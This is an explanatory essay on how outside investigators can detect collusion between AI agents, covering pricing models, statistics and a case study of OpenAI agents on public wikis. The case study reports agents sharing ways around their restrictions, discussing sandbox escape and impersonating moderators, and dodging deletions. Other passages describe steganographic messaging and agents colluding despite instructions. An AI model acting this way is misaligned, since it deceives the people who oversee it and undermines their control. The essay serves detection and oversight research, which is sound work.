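# Detecting collusion between AI agents from public evidence

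## What counts as collusion and what an outsider can see

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as posting messages, bidding in auctions or setting prices, without a person directing each one. Agents collude when they coordinate to gain an advantage at others' expense or by breaking the rules they operate under. Many of their actions are publicly visible on wikis, in online shops and in public tenders, but only the companies that build and run the agents have access to the reasoning behind them. An outside investigator therefore has to infer coordination mostly from the actions.

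In May and June 2026, a large group of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on a dormant German-language wiki. They had to look up facts on the web under time pressure, and because many had the same questions, they left each other the answers. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and colleagues documented the posts on the website collusion.wiki, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon confirmed its role.

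Pricing agents can reach a similar result without exchanging messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which competing sellers set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. The sellers' prices settled above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one seller to undercut its rival for a single period, the rival lowered its price too, and then both prices recovered.

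### Three definitions and where they part

An economist would call the second case collusion but might not use the word for the first. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a definition from Harrington (2018), which reserves the term for firms whose strategies reward each other for keeping to a supracompetitive price (one above the price that competing sellers would reach) and punish any departure from it. Calvano and colleagues, in a passage reproduced in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), explain that this scheme distinguishes collusion from a failure to optimise. Two badly trained agents may both charge too much because neither has discovered that a lower price would earn more, and the high price will not last once one of them does. Under a working punishment scheme, a lower price would not earn more, because the rival's response would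 cancel the gain.

"Punishment" here means a response to a price cut that meets two requirements from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). The response has to make the cut unprofitable, and carrying it out has to be in the punisher's own interest, since otherwise the threat isn't credible. A drop in a rival's price after a cut is not enough by itself to meet either requirement.

Lawyers look for an agreement. US courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, as requiring one, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that high prices are generally lawful when autonomous algorithms set them without ever communicating. The wiki investigators needed a third meaning because their agents sold nothing. On collusion.wiki they explain that agents "collude" when they help one another do better at their task by means the developers never intended.

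These definitions classify the same cases differently. Calvano's sellers meet the economist's definition, at least on the experimenters' reading of the price dip, but not the lawyer's, because nobody agreed to anything. The wiki agents meet the investigators' definition but not the economist's, because they had no price to keep high and no undercutting to punish. Competition law would also be hard to apply to them, because as far as outsiders can tell, one company ran all the agents, so there was no second party to agree with. In *Topkins*, a US case that *Learning to Charge More* describes, poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code instructing their pricing software to carry out the agreement. This meets the lawyer's definition but not the investigators', because the software did what its operators wanted.

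Economists disagree about whether high prices count as collusion when no threat of punishment sustains them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two sellers who have no means of colluding, explicitly or implicitly, and still arrive at the prices a cartel would choose. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites a mechanism with a similar result, in which agents that learn alongside one another make correlated errors in estimating what each price will earn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes Harrington and then uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive price. The best argument for this broad usage is that buyers pay the same either way. The practical argument against it is that an investigator can't tell from high prices alone whether the sellers responded to one another, and a remedy aimed at retaliation would not correct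 shared estimation errors.

Defining collusion by coordination and advantage covers both the wiki and the price-setting sellers without counting every high price as collusion. Idowu and colleagues use a similar definition from the economics literature, in which collusion is a coordinated deviation from rules or norms by several actors to gain an advantage at the expense of others. The word "coordinated" is the weak point, because it leaves harmful collusion hard to distinguish from the useful cooperation that people build multi-agent systems for.

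The definition of collusion also affects what evidence would settle a case. Reward and punishment show up in prices, but only if someone undercuts the others while an outsider is watching. An agreement may leave messages, or no evidence at all. Records of what developers intended are mostly inside the company, and the wiki investigators had to infer intent, noting that the agents were not supposed to be able to write to the internet.

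Collusion is explicit when the parties arrange it through messages and tacit when each party sustains it by observing and reacting to what the others do. The wiki case was explicit, while Calvano's sellers colluded tacitly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds a steganographic form, in which agents hide their messages inside innocent-looking behaviour, such as their choice of words or the amount or timing of a bid. This is a kind of explicit collusion because the agents still exchange messages, but to an outsider it will usually look like tacit collusion or no collusion at all.

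### Why tacit collusion can hold

A high price that no contract protects seems hard to sustain, since any seller could undercut it slightly and take all the customers. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on how much the seller values later profits, and the simplest model gives an exact threshold.

Suppose n identical sellers charge the same high price and split the market equally, earning a combined profit of π each period. If anyone undercuts, all of them revert to competition from the next period on, which drives profit to zero. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit next period, so with δ = 0.9 a profit of 100 next period counts as 90 now. It reflects the sellers' impatience and the chance that the market will not last.

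Keeping to the high price is worth π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)). Undercutting it slightly earns π once and nothing afterwards.

Keeping to it is at least as good when π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 with two sellers and 0.8 with five. It rises because each seller's share of the combined profit shrinks as sellers are added, while a seller that undercuts still takes the whole profit once. If the combined profit is 100 per period and δ = 0.6, keeping the agreed price is worth 50/0.4 = 125 to each of two sellers. That is more than the single gain of 100 from undercutting, so neither undercuts. With five sellers, keeping the price is worth only 20/0.4 = 50 to each, so each has a reason to undercut.

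The punishment in this model is credible because a seller loses nothing by joining the price war. Once everyone else charges the competitive price, a seller that charges more sells nothing.

Fast repricing makes the threshold easy to meet. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9999, which would support collusion among thousands of sellers if patience were all that mattered. But rivals also need time to notice a price cut. If they take k periods to respond, the undercutter keeps the whole market for k periods and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With δ = 0.9, two sellers can sustain collusion with a delay of up to six periods, and five sellers with a delay of up to two. Posted prices that an agent can read within minutes shorten the delay, so the public data that lets an outsider study a market also helps its sellers police one another.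 Idowu and colleagues mention that authorities sometimes restrict the release of detailed market data for this reason.

The condition shows only that a high price can last. Competition is also a stable outcome at every value of δ, so a market that clears the threshold easily may still be perfectly competitive. A price war also does not prove that collusion was absent. When sellers cannot see each other's prices and have to guess from their own sales, a slump in demand looks like cheating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* notes, citing Green and Porter's model, that punishment can then start even though nobody deviated.

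How the model applies to agents built on large language models is less clear. A programmer sets the discount factor in a Q-learning program, but a language-model agent has no such number, so an instruction like "maximise long-run profit" has to serve the same purpose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites work in which Fish and colleagues directly examine whether such agents reason about the risk of a price war before deciding against a price cut.

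### The kinds of public trace

A public trace is any record of an agent's activity that outsiders can read. Traces differ in which forms of collusion they can expose and in how easily they mislead.

The content of posts is the most direct evidence. If one agent asks a question and another answers it, an outsider can see without any statistics that they communicated, and the text often shows what the advantage was. Content can also expose coordination among sellers. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission objected to container shipping companies publicly announcing future price rises, and had them stop publishing non-binding intentions. But posts are weak evidence of what agents actually do, since an agent can propose a scheme it never carries out, or collude while posting nothing suspicious.

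Names help an investigator count agents and sort them into groups. On the wiki, the agents chose names such as "OpenAIResearcher", often with words from their task or a date, and the investigators counted more than 3,700 distinct names. But names are easy to invent, and anybody could have typed "OpenAIResearcher".

Timing shows who acted first, and this limits who could have influenced whom. One wiki agent posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another reported having used it. This fits transmission from the first to the second and rules out the reverse. In a market, the equivalent is the lag between one seller's price change and its rival's. Simultaneous price changes are harder to interpret, because two sellers facing the same rise in costs will also raise prices together.

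Network addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet, can help show who ran an agent. A public registry names the organisation that received each block of addresses. Often that organisation is a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers, so the address identifies the company but not the customer who ran the agent. Nearly all the wiki edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

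Tacit collusion shows up mainly in prices. A price series shows how high prices are, how often they change and how sellers respond to a cut. It does not show costs, and some estimate of costs is needed to tell whether a price is supracompetitive. Margins are much more informative than prices because they are price minus cost. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after algorithmic pricing arrived.

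Bids contain information that posted prices lack, because each bid is made against particular rivals for a particular contract. An outsider can look for signs of collusion in who bid, who stayed away, how close the losing bids came to the winning one, and whether the winners took turns. How much of this the outsider can see depends largely on whether the auctioneer publishes the losing bids. Bidders can also hide signals in their bids, for instance in the last digits, so the bids may be both the collusive conduct and the means of arranging it.

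### Four observers and their records

| Observer | Records it holds or can obtain | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Posts and edit histories, posted prices, published tender results, on some sites network addresses | Private and deleted material, most server logs, costs, the agents' reasoning |
| The service operator (a wiki, marketplace or exchange) | Server logs, account details, orders and unsuccessful bids | Activity on other services, the agents' instructions and reasoning |
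| A regulator with legal powers | Whatever the law lets it demand from the others or obliges them to report | Records that nobody kept or that lie beyond its jurisdiction |
| The agents' developer | Instructions, training set-up, logs of actions, chain of thought | Other companies' agents, and what other users of a service did |

The wiki investigators acknowledged that they could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. They expected that text to provide much more evidence of motive and strategy.

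Unlike an outsider, a service operator can check its logs to see whether one agent opened a page that another left. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems for agents like those on the German wiki. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), it found unauthorised edits, nearly all in test areas, and millions of automated requests, but no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate. Some agents had taken notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation said this "did not appear to turn into coordination" (Engadget, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*). A negative finding from an operator deserves more weight than the same finding from a reader of public pages, but it covers only that operator's systems. Agents'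 traces can be scattered widely across other sites, as Nolan (2026) shows in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

In markets, what the operator can see matters even more. Reid and colleagues propose that marketplaces watch for synchronised price moves and mutually reinforcing bids across nominally independent sellers, a pattern no single seller's records would contain. They assign the monitoring of reasoning text to the company that deploys the agent, which may be a shop using a model that another company developed. The deploying company usually gains from collusion at its customers' expense, so it has little incentive to look for it.

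How much a regulator can see depends on what others must tell it. The European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, and no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. Constantin points out that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not fit cleanly into either category.

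The developer has the most detailed records and decides who else may read them. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study AI risk. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and allowed only a few days on site. The records may also be getting less informative. When OpenAI evaluated Astra, its newest model at the time, it found that the chain of thought can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

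## Setting out the rival explanations and the strength of evidence needed

Suppose an investigator suspects that the pricing agents of two online sellers, A and B, are colluding. That suspicion alone fits almost any data, because high prices can be read as collusion and a price war as punishment for breaking it. To make it testable, the investigator needs a more specific claim, such as that between March and May, whenever A cut its price without a change in costs, B's agent undercut A within a day and both prices recovered within two weeks. This claim would be false if B ignored most of A's cuts.

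The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If B would answer a cut within a day 80% of the time under collusion and 20% of the time otherwise, each cut answered within a day has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of collusion. Each cut not answered within a day has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, which is equally strong evidence against collusion.

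The innocent explanation needs to be equally precise. A null model is a description of what the data would look like if the agents were not coordinating, and the choice of null model can decide the result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) proves that for any pattern of right and wrong answers across a group of AI models, there is some hidden factor that would make the answers look independent once an analyst accounts for it. An analyst who can invent a common cause after seeing the data can therefore explain away any amount of agreement. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to choose several null models from theory rather than from the data, and to check whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

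### The ladder of claims

"These agents are colluding" bundles together several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it adds | What public traces can show |
|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | Two agents do the same thing | Yes, wherever the actions are public |
| Statistical dependence | One agent's actions help predict the other's, beyond what shared conditions predict | Yes, if an outsider can measure the shared conditions |
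| Communication | Information passes from one agent to another in messages | Only if the messages are public and readable |
| Coordination for gain | The agents adjust to each other and benefit | Often for prices and bids; elsewhere the benefit may be invisible |
| Intent | An agent or its operator aims at the benefit | Rarely, and only by inference |

Dependence between two agents' actions does not establish that one influenced the other. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They tested whether one seller's past prices helped predict its rival's next price better than the rival's own past prices did alone. As they point out, a positive result shows influence only if no unobserved common cause drives both series. Their simulation had fixed costs and no hidden shocks to demand, but an outsider studying a real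 market can't assume either condition.

Tacit collusion involves no communication, so a lack of messages does not rule out collusion between two sellers. Nor do messages prove that the agents' behaviour changed. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, separates collusion that agents are instructed to carry out from collusion that appears in their behaviour, and uses the term "collusion-on-paper" for attempts that barely change what the agents do. The wiki case went beyond this, as Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that later agents used some of the posted answers. The posts do not show how much their scores improved.

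Intent is the hardest claim to establish, and even an agent's reasoning text may not settle it. In Lee and Park's three-seller markets, GPT-5's written account of which rivals it was watching matched its pricing behaviour perfectly, but its prices stayed above the competitive level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper, reports that agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion even when told not to collude. The experimenters could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect the steering from the reasoning text.

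### Five rival explanations

Agents in the same situation often find the same solution independently. Two sellers with the same supplier will both raise prices when the supplier does, and each may match the other's price cut because matching is the most profitable response. An investigator can test for this independent adaptation by looking for a seller that faces the same conditions but whose agent does not track its rivals' prices. If that seller's prices follow the same path, the conditions are enough to explain the path. It is harder to establish whether a particular response to a rival was the most profitable, and this requires a test of competitive conduct.

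A common cause, such as a shared model, prompt, data feed or cost shock, acts on both agents directly. If a pricing company updates its software and two rivals' prices jump on the same day, the investigator should check whether prices also jumped at the company's other customers. A similar jump at a shop that sells something else in another country would suggest that the update was the cause, because two colluding sellers have no reason to coordinate with that shop.

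One agent may also have used many of the 3,700 names that agents left on the site. This is hard to rule out, because an agent that loses its memory between sessions might leave notes for its next session and then sign in under a new name. An answer posted under one name at noon and reused under another at one o'clock fits this explanation as well as it fits cooperation between two agents. The evidence for separate agents would be much stronger if two names exchanged messages at the same time, each working on a different question and lacking information the other had.

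People can pose as agents, and the reverse is possible too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that some posts discussed impersonating the site's moderators. The pace of posting helps a little in telling people from agents. About 18,000 messages in six weeks is more than 400 a day, which is too many for a few people typing by hand but easy for one person with a script. A better test is whether the activity changes in response to something only the suspected operator would know. collusion.wiki reports that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out about it, well before the investigators published. Pranksters with no connection to OpenAI would have had no reason to stop then.

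The same drop counts against OpenAI having authorised the coordination, as does the fact that the agents were not supposed to be able to write to the internet. In a market, the natural check is ownership records, because two storefronts owned by one company are not competitors. Authorisation is a defence only when the rules the agents might have broken are the operator's own. When customers are harmed, as they were in *Topkins*, the operator's approval makes matters worse.

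### When agents share a model

Teachers treat a shared mistake as a sign of copying because there are usually many ways to be wrong. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of collusion between language models, because they often make the same mistakes without any contact.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Sharing a developer or an underlying architecture each raised agreement on the Hugging Face questions by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models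 also agreed more, whoever built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

A newer measurement is higher but comes from a much narrower test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 305 four-option questions, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' answers clustered more by ability than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since several of the hardest referred to a document the models had not received.

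Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

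Researchers disagree about how much of the agreement comes from the models and how much from the questions. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a null model that allows some questions to be harder than others, the excess agreement shrank sharply and for some pairs turned slightly negative. But their method also found almost no excess among OpenAI's models when applied to those models alone, and the excess appeared as they added models from other developers. When all the models in a group are similar, their shared failures look like the result of hard questions. An investigator has the same difficulty in a market where all the sellers use similar models, because there are no sellers using different models to compare them with.

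Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for another feature of the questions, how tempting particular wrong answers are. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found an excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess was about 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Their correction uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model could still account for some of the excess.

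Similar wording is also weak evidence of contact. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give similar replies to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier study used replies to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Even when two replies to the same prompt contained different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The right baseline for an investigator comparing posts is therefore posts by other agents working on the same task.

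The rate at which independent agents match can greatly affect the result of a copying test. Suppose two agents give the same wrong answer to ten four-option questions, and that an agent copying the other would always match it. If independent agents would match a third of the time, each match has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the ten together have a ratio of about 59,000. With Kim and colleagues' 60%, each match has a ratio of 1/0.6, and the combined ratio is about 165. With 87%, the combined ratio is about 4. This calculation treats the questions as unrelated, which favors a finding of copying.

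Evidence of collusion is stronger when an agent has information it could not have produced from its own model and task. Xinhua reports that after a moderator began deleting pages, some wiki agents made backup pages with names beginning with "ZZZ", apparently so that those pages would be deleted last. Several copies of one model might think of that separately. But the agents also exchanged timing information about later rounds of their tasks, which an agent that had not reached those rounds would have had to get from elsewhere. For prices, the equivalent is to compare pairs of competing sellers with pairs of sellers that use the same model but never meet. When no such pairs exist, permutation tests can supply a baseline by reshuffling the records to show how much similarity arises by chance.

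### From a flag to a probability

The probability that a flagged pair of sellers is colluding depends on how common collusion is. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs collude, and a test catches 90% of the colluding pairs but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 45 colluding pairs and about 498 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged pairs are colluding.

Odds give the same answer more quickly:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

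The odds before the test are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The test's likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which brings the odds to 18 to 199, again a probability of about 8%. A second, independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by another 18, to 324 to 199, a probability of about 62%. About 40.5 colluding pairs and 25 innocent ones fail both tests.

The probability of collusion depends on the starting odds as well as the test result. If a tip-off had already narrowed the search to a group in which one pair in ten colludes, a single flag would raise the probability to 67%. Nobody knows the true share in a real market, so an investigator should report the result for several plausible values. Reaching 95% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 3,800 from the original odds, but only 171 from odds of one in ten. The ten shared mistakes would exceed both thresholds under random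 guessing. At 60% agreement they would fall just short of the lower threshold, and at 87% they would fall far short of it. How certain a court needs to be is a separate legal question.

The rise to 62% also requires the second test to make its mistakes on different pairs from the first. Suppose 400 of the 498 false alarms come from sellers that run the same model. One test compares price levels and the other the timing of price changes, but the shared model makes both tests flag these pairs every time. The second test then clears nearly all of the other 98 pairs but none of the 400, leaving about 405 innocent pairs alongside the 40.5 colluding ones. The probability of collusion rises only from 8% to 9%, because the second test has a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 among pairs the first test flagged.

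The same problem arises when investigators use language models to judge whether a set of posts looks collusive. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for how many independent judgements N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. In tests on small models, Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those values, ten runs of one model provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judgements, and so do two different models. The formula describes averages of errors on two-choice questions, so it is only a rough guide to how much a second AI reviewer adds.

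### What a search that finds nothing is worth

A negative result also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding nothing if the agents collude divided by the probability of finding nothing if they don't. The seller test misses 10% of colluding pairs and clears 95% of innocent ones, so its negative result has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. Someone who put the probability of collusion at 50% before the test should lower it to just under 10% after a negative result. If the test caught only 20% of colluding pairs, the ratio would be 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and the probability would fall only to 46%.

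Spiro tested whether AI models influenced community forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. After ChatGPT's release, the forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but Spiro found no significant AI influence after allowing for the forecasts' general movement towards the truth. This negative result is weak evidence, because with 179 questions the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated. The result was therefore about 0.77/0.95, or 0.81, times as likely if there was an effect of that size as if there was none. As Spiro acknowledges, it rules out neither zero influence nor a meaningful amount.

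The lack of reports of agents on public websites was weak evidence that they were absent, partly because few people were looking. After the report on the German wiki appeared, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July. A search limited to large platforms would have missed this wiki. Even a complete search of a site covers only what the site kept, and the German wiki saved only edits above 64 characters, according to collusion.wiki.

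Hidden messages are even harder to detect. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) presents a method for detecting covert coordination without access to the agents' models, and describes the conditions under which such detection must fail. Under those conditions, a negative result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however carefully the investigator searched.

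An investigator can estimate the chance of detection by planting known cases, such as invented collusive price series added to the real data, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate applies only to the kind of collusion planted, so a search that finds nine in ten planted price wars may still miss every hidden message.

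## Finding and preserving public traces

The investigators who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki had no tip-off. After the attack on Hugging Face, they searched the public web for other agents by several methods. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site agents might be able to write on, and got a list that included early wikis. The search led them in late August 2026 to DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so thousands of new ones were easy to notice. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that the investigators recognised the writers as agents by their speed and by their focus on technical questions like those AI companies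 use to test models.

### The agents on DseWiki

The agents' first known attempts to edit a public wiki were on 11 May 2026, on a site other than DseWiki. They first posted successfully on DseWiki on 24 May. Their early posts there were lists of links useful for their tasks. A volunteer moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up on 2 June.

Activity jumped on 16 June. Over the next week the agents made about 13,000 edits, or one every 47 seconds, and began to address each other directly. The design of their look-up task explains why they communicated. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question, nearly 16 minutes in one example. A long break followed, and then the agent might have only 65 seconds to answer the next question, which it had not seen in advance. An agent that had reached the second question could tell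 others with the same questions what to look up during their break.

The agents passed on answers and ways around their restrictions. They also stored compressed parts of a US education data set across several pages.

The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after OpenAI employees apparently first viewed the pages. They resumed only briefly, on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic. The investigators published their report on 4 September, so most of the record had been public for more than ten weeks before any outsider reported it.

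### How deletions changed the record

The moderator began deleting the agents' pages while the agents were still posting. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters in an article carried by The Standard that the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. The investigators rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, but a few are permanently lost. DseWiki does not save short edits, and neither does Fractal, another affected wiki, which has a higher cut-off of 100 characters. A percentage or a place name is far shorter than either cut-off, so some of the most useful answers may have left no trace.

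The lost pages are also unlikely to be a random sample. An agent observed on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, which would put those with names early in the alphabet at greatest risk. Agents then made backup pages, which inflate the edit count because they duplicate existing material.

The deletions produced some evidence too. An agent that warns others about a clean-up must have been watching the site, and the warning makes sense only if the agent expected others to read it. To use this evidence, an investigator needs the time of each deletion and each post. The investigators kept the moderators' deletions in their data so that others can compare them with the posts.

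### What the published counts measure

News accounts give several sizes for the same episode. Most of the differences disappear once each figure has a definition.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | Agents' posts across the wikis in the investigators' report |
| About 17,000 edits | Edits on DseWiki alone that appear to be by agents, in the 22 September version of the report |
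| More than 15,000 edits | Edits on DseWiki, as Reuters reported on 4 September |
| 14,591 revisions | Saved versions of pages in the released data |
| About 13,000 edits | Edits on DseWiki in the week from 16 June |
| More than 3,700 names | Distinct names the agents gave themselves |

Ars Technica reported that all 18,000 posts were on DseWiki, which slightly overstates that site's share. *Explore like your agent did*, a page on an openly editable site, attributes 92% of the revisions in a copy of the data to DseWiki. The page is a weak source, but 92% of 18,000 is about 16,600, which is close to the investigators' own figure for DseWiki.

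There are fewer revisions than edits, probably because some edits left no saved text. Any total taken from the investigators' online data explorer needs a date, because they have added sites to their findings since September.

None of these figures counts separate messages. An agent that corrects one line three times makes three edits, and a backup page may repeat an earlier post in full. Dividing 18,000 posts by 3,700 names gives about five posts per name, which is the average per agent only if each agent used one name.

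The reported length of the episode varies in the same way. Ars Technica gives six weeks, which matches the time from the first attempts on 11 May to the stop on 22 June. Nolan gives roughly two months, which is closer to the time from 11 May to the last edits on 2 July. The main activity on DseWiki lasted 30 days, from 24 May to 22 June.

### Making a record that others can check

An investigator should save the pages and their full edit histories before contacting the site's owner or the company, because either may remove them. For Wikipedia and its sister sites, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* describes a public tool that lists a user's edits across all those sites and another that finds who added a given passage. Smaller wikis may have no such tools, so a complete copy matters more there. Working from a saved copy also avoids further visits to the site. DseWiki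 publishes its visitors' network addresses, so each visit by an investigator adds to the log and may reveal that somebody is looking.

The investigator should keep the saved files unaltered, along with the server's timestamps and time zone. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets others confirm later that nobody has changed the file. The investigator should also record how long the site keeps old versions, what it never saves and when the capture took place. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a gap means the agents were silent or the site discarded their posts.

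Server timestamps are more reliable than dates inside the posts. Each agent had apparently received a different, random date as part of its task, so the dates in the agents' names are unreliable. Secondary records can also be wrong. AI-generated summaries in the OECD's incident monitor misdate the wiki episode by years. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it began in May 2023. An analyst who combined the two records could wrongly conclude that agents had taken over the wiki twice.

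Investigators should remove personal data from the public copy but keep it in the original. Replacing each person's name with a consistent code keeps conversations readable. The wiki investigators went further and left out people's posts, apart from the moderators' deletions. This protects privacy but prevents outsiders from checking whether the investigators separated people from agents correctly. The risk of error was small on DseWiki because people had almost stopped using it. On a busy site, investigators should at least publish the rule they used and the number of posts it excluded.

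Releasing the data lets other people test the findings with their own methods. Willison turned the wiki data into a searchable database on the day of publication.

Each version of the report itself also needs to be preserved, because investigators correct and extend their findings. On 4 September, the technology site tbreak reported from the first version that the attempts of 11 May were on a cluster of German-language wikis. Willison's summary the same day placed them on a practice page of UseModWiki. In the version of 22 September, the site is publictestwiki.com. The date of the attempts did not change, but someone looking for earlier traces would have started on a different site.

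The numbers in other claims changed. The Reuters article of 4 September reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, and the later version of the report gives about 17,000. Axios reports that the investigators added ten previously undisclosed sites within about a week. These changes don't affect the main finding, but a reader who has only the two versions can't tell whether a new number corrects a mistake, reflects new evidence or uses a different definition. A dated log should give the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change.

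### Searching for more sites

Within hours of the report's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that it had not mentioned. According to Axios, he had given the released data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases the wiki agents used. Reuters found that many other investigators looked for strings of data identical to those on the German wiki, posted elsewhere at around the same time. Some compared usernames, and others looked for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa.

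An identical string on two sites is strong evidence of a link if an agent made it up, as with an unusual page name. It is much weaker evidence if agents on both sites could have copied it from the same government table. Two sets of posts about cancer in Iowa suggest that the agents had the same task, but they may have worked on it separately. A match from June is stronger evidence than one from October, because after 4 September anyone could copy a name or phrase from the released data.

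Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. Three had posted theirs on social media, and the others shared them privately. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. The group that found the German wiki counted 23, and Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10. Most of the investigators identified the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and two university-run link shorteners. All the investigators Reuters spoke to agreed there were more than 10 sites, but Reuters could not verify every claim individually. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, later said OpenAI had contacted it about possible activity on its site.

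Some of the disagreement may arise because investigators define a site differently. Leitner hosts six of the affected wikis, which an investigator could count as six sites or as one host. Nolan reports that agents also took data from an FBI crime-statistics site, which belongs on a list of places where agents broke the rules but not necessarily on one of places where they left messages. Investigators probably also used different standards of evidence. Axios reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, but most finds were only a handful of posts and much of the material had not been independently confirmed.

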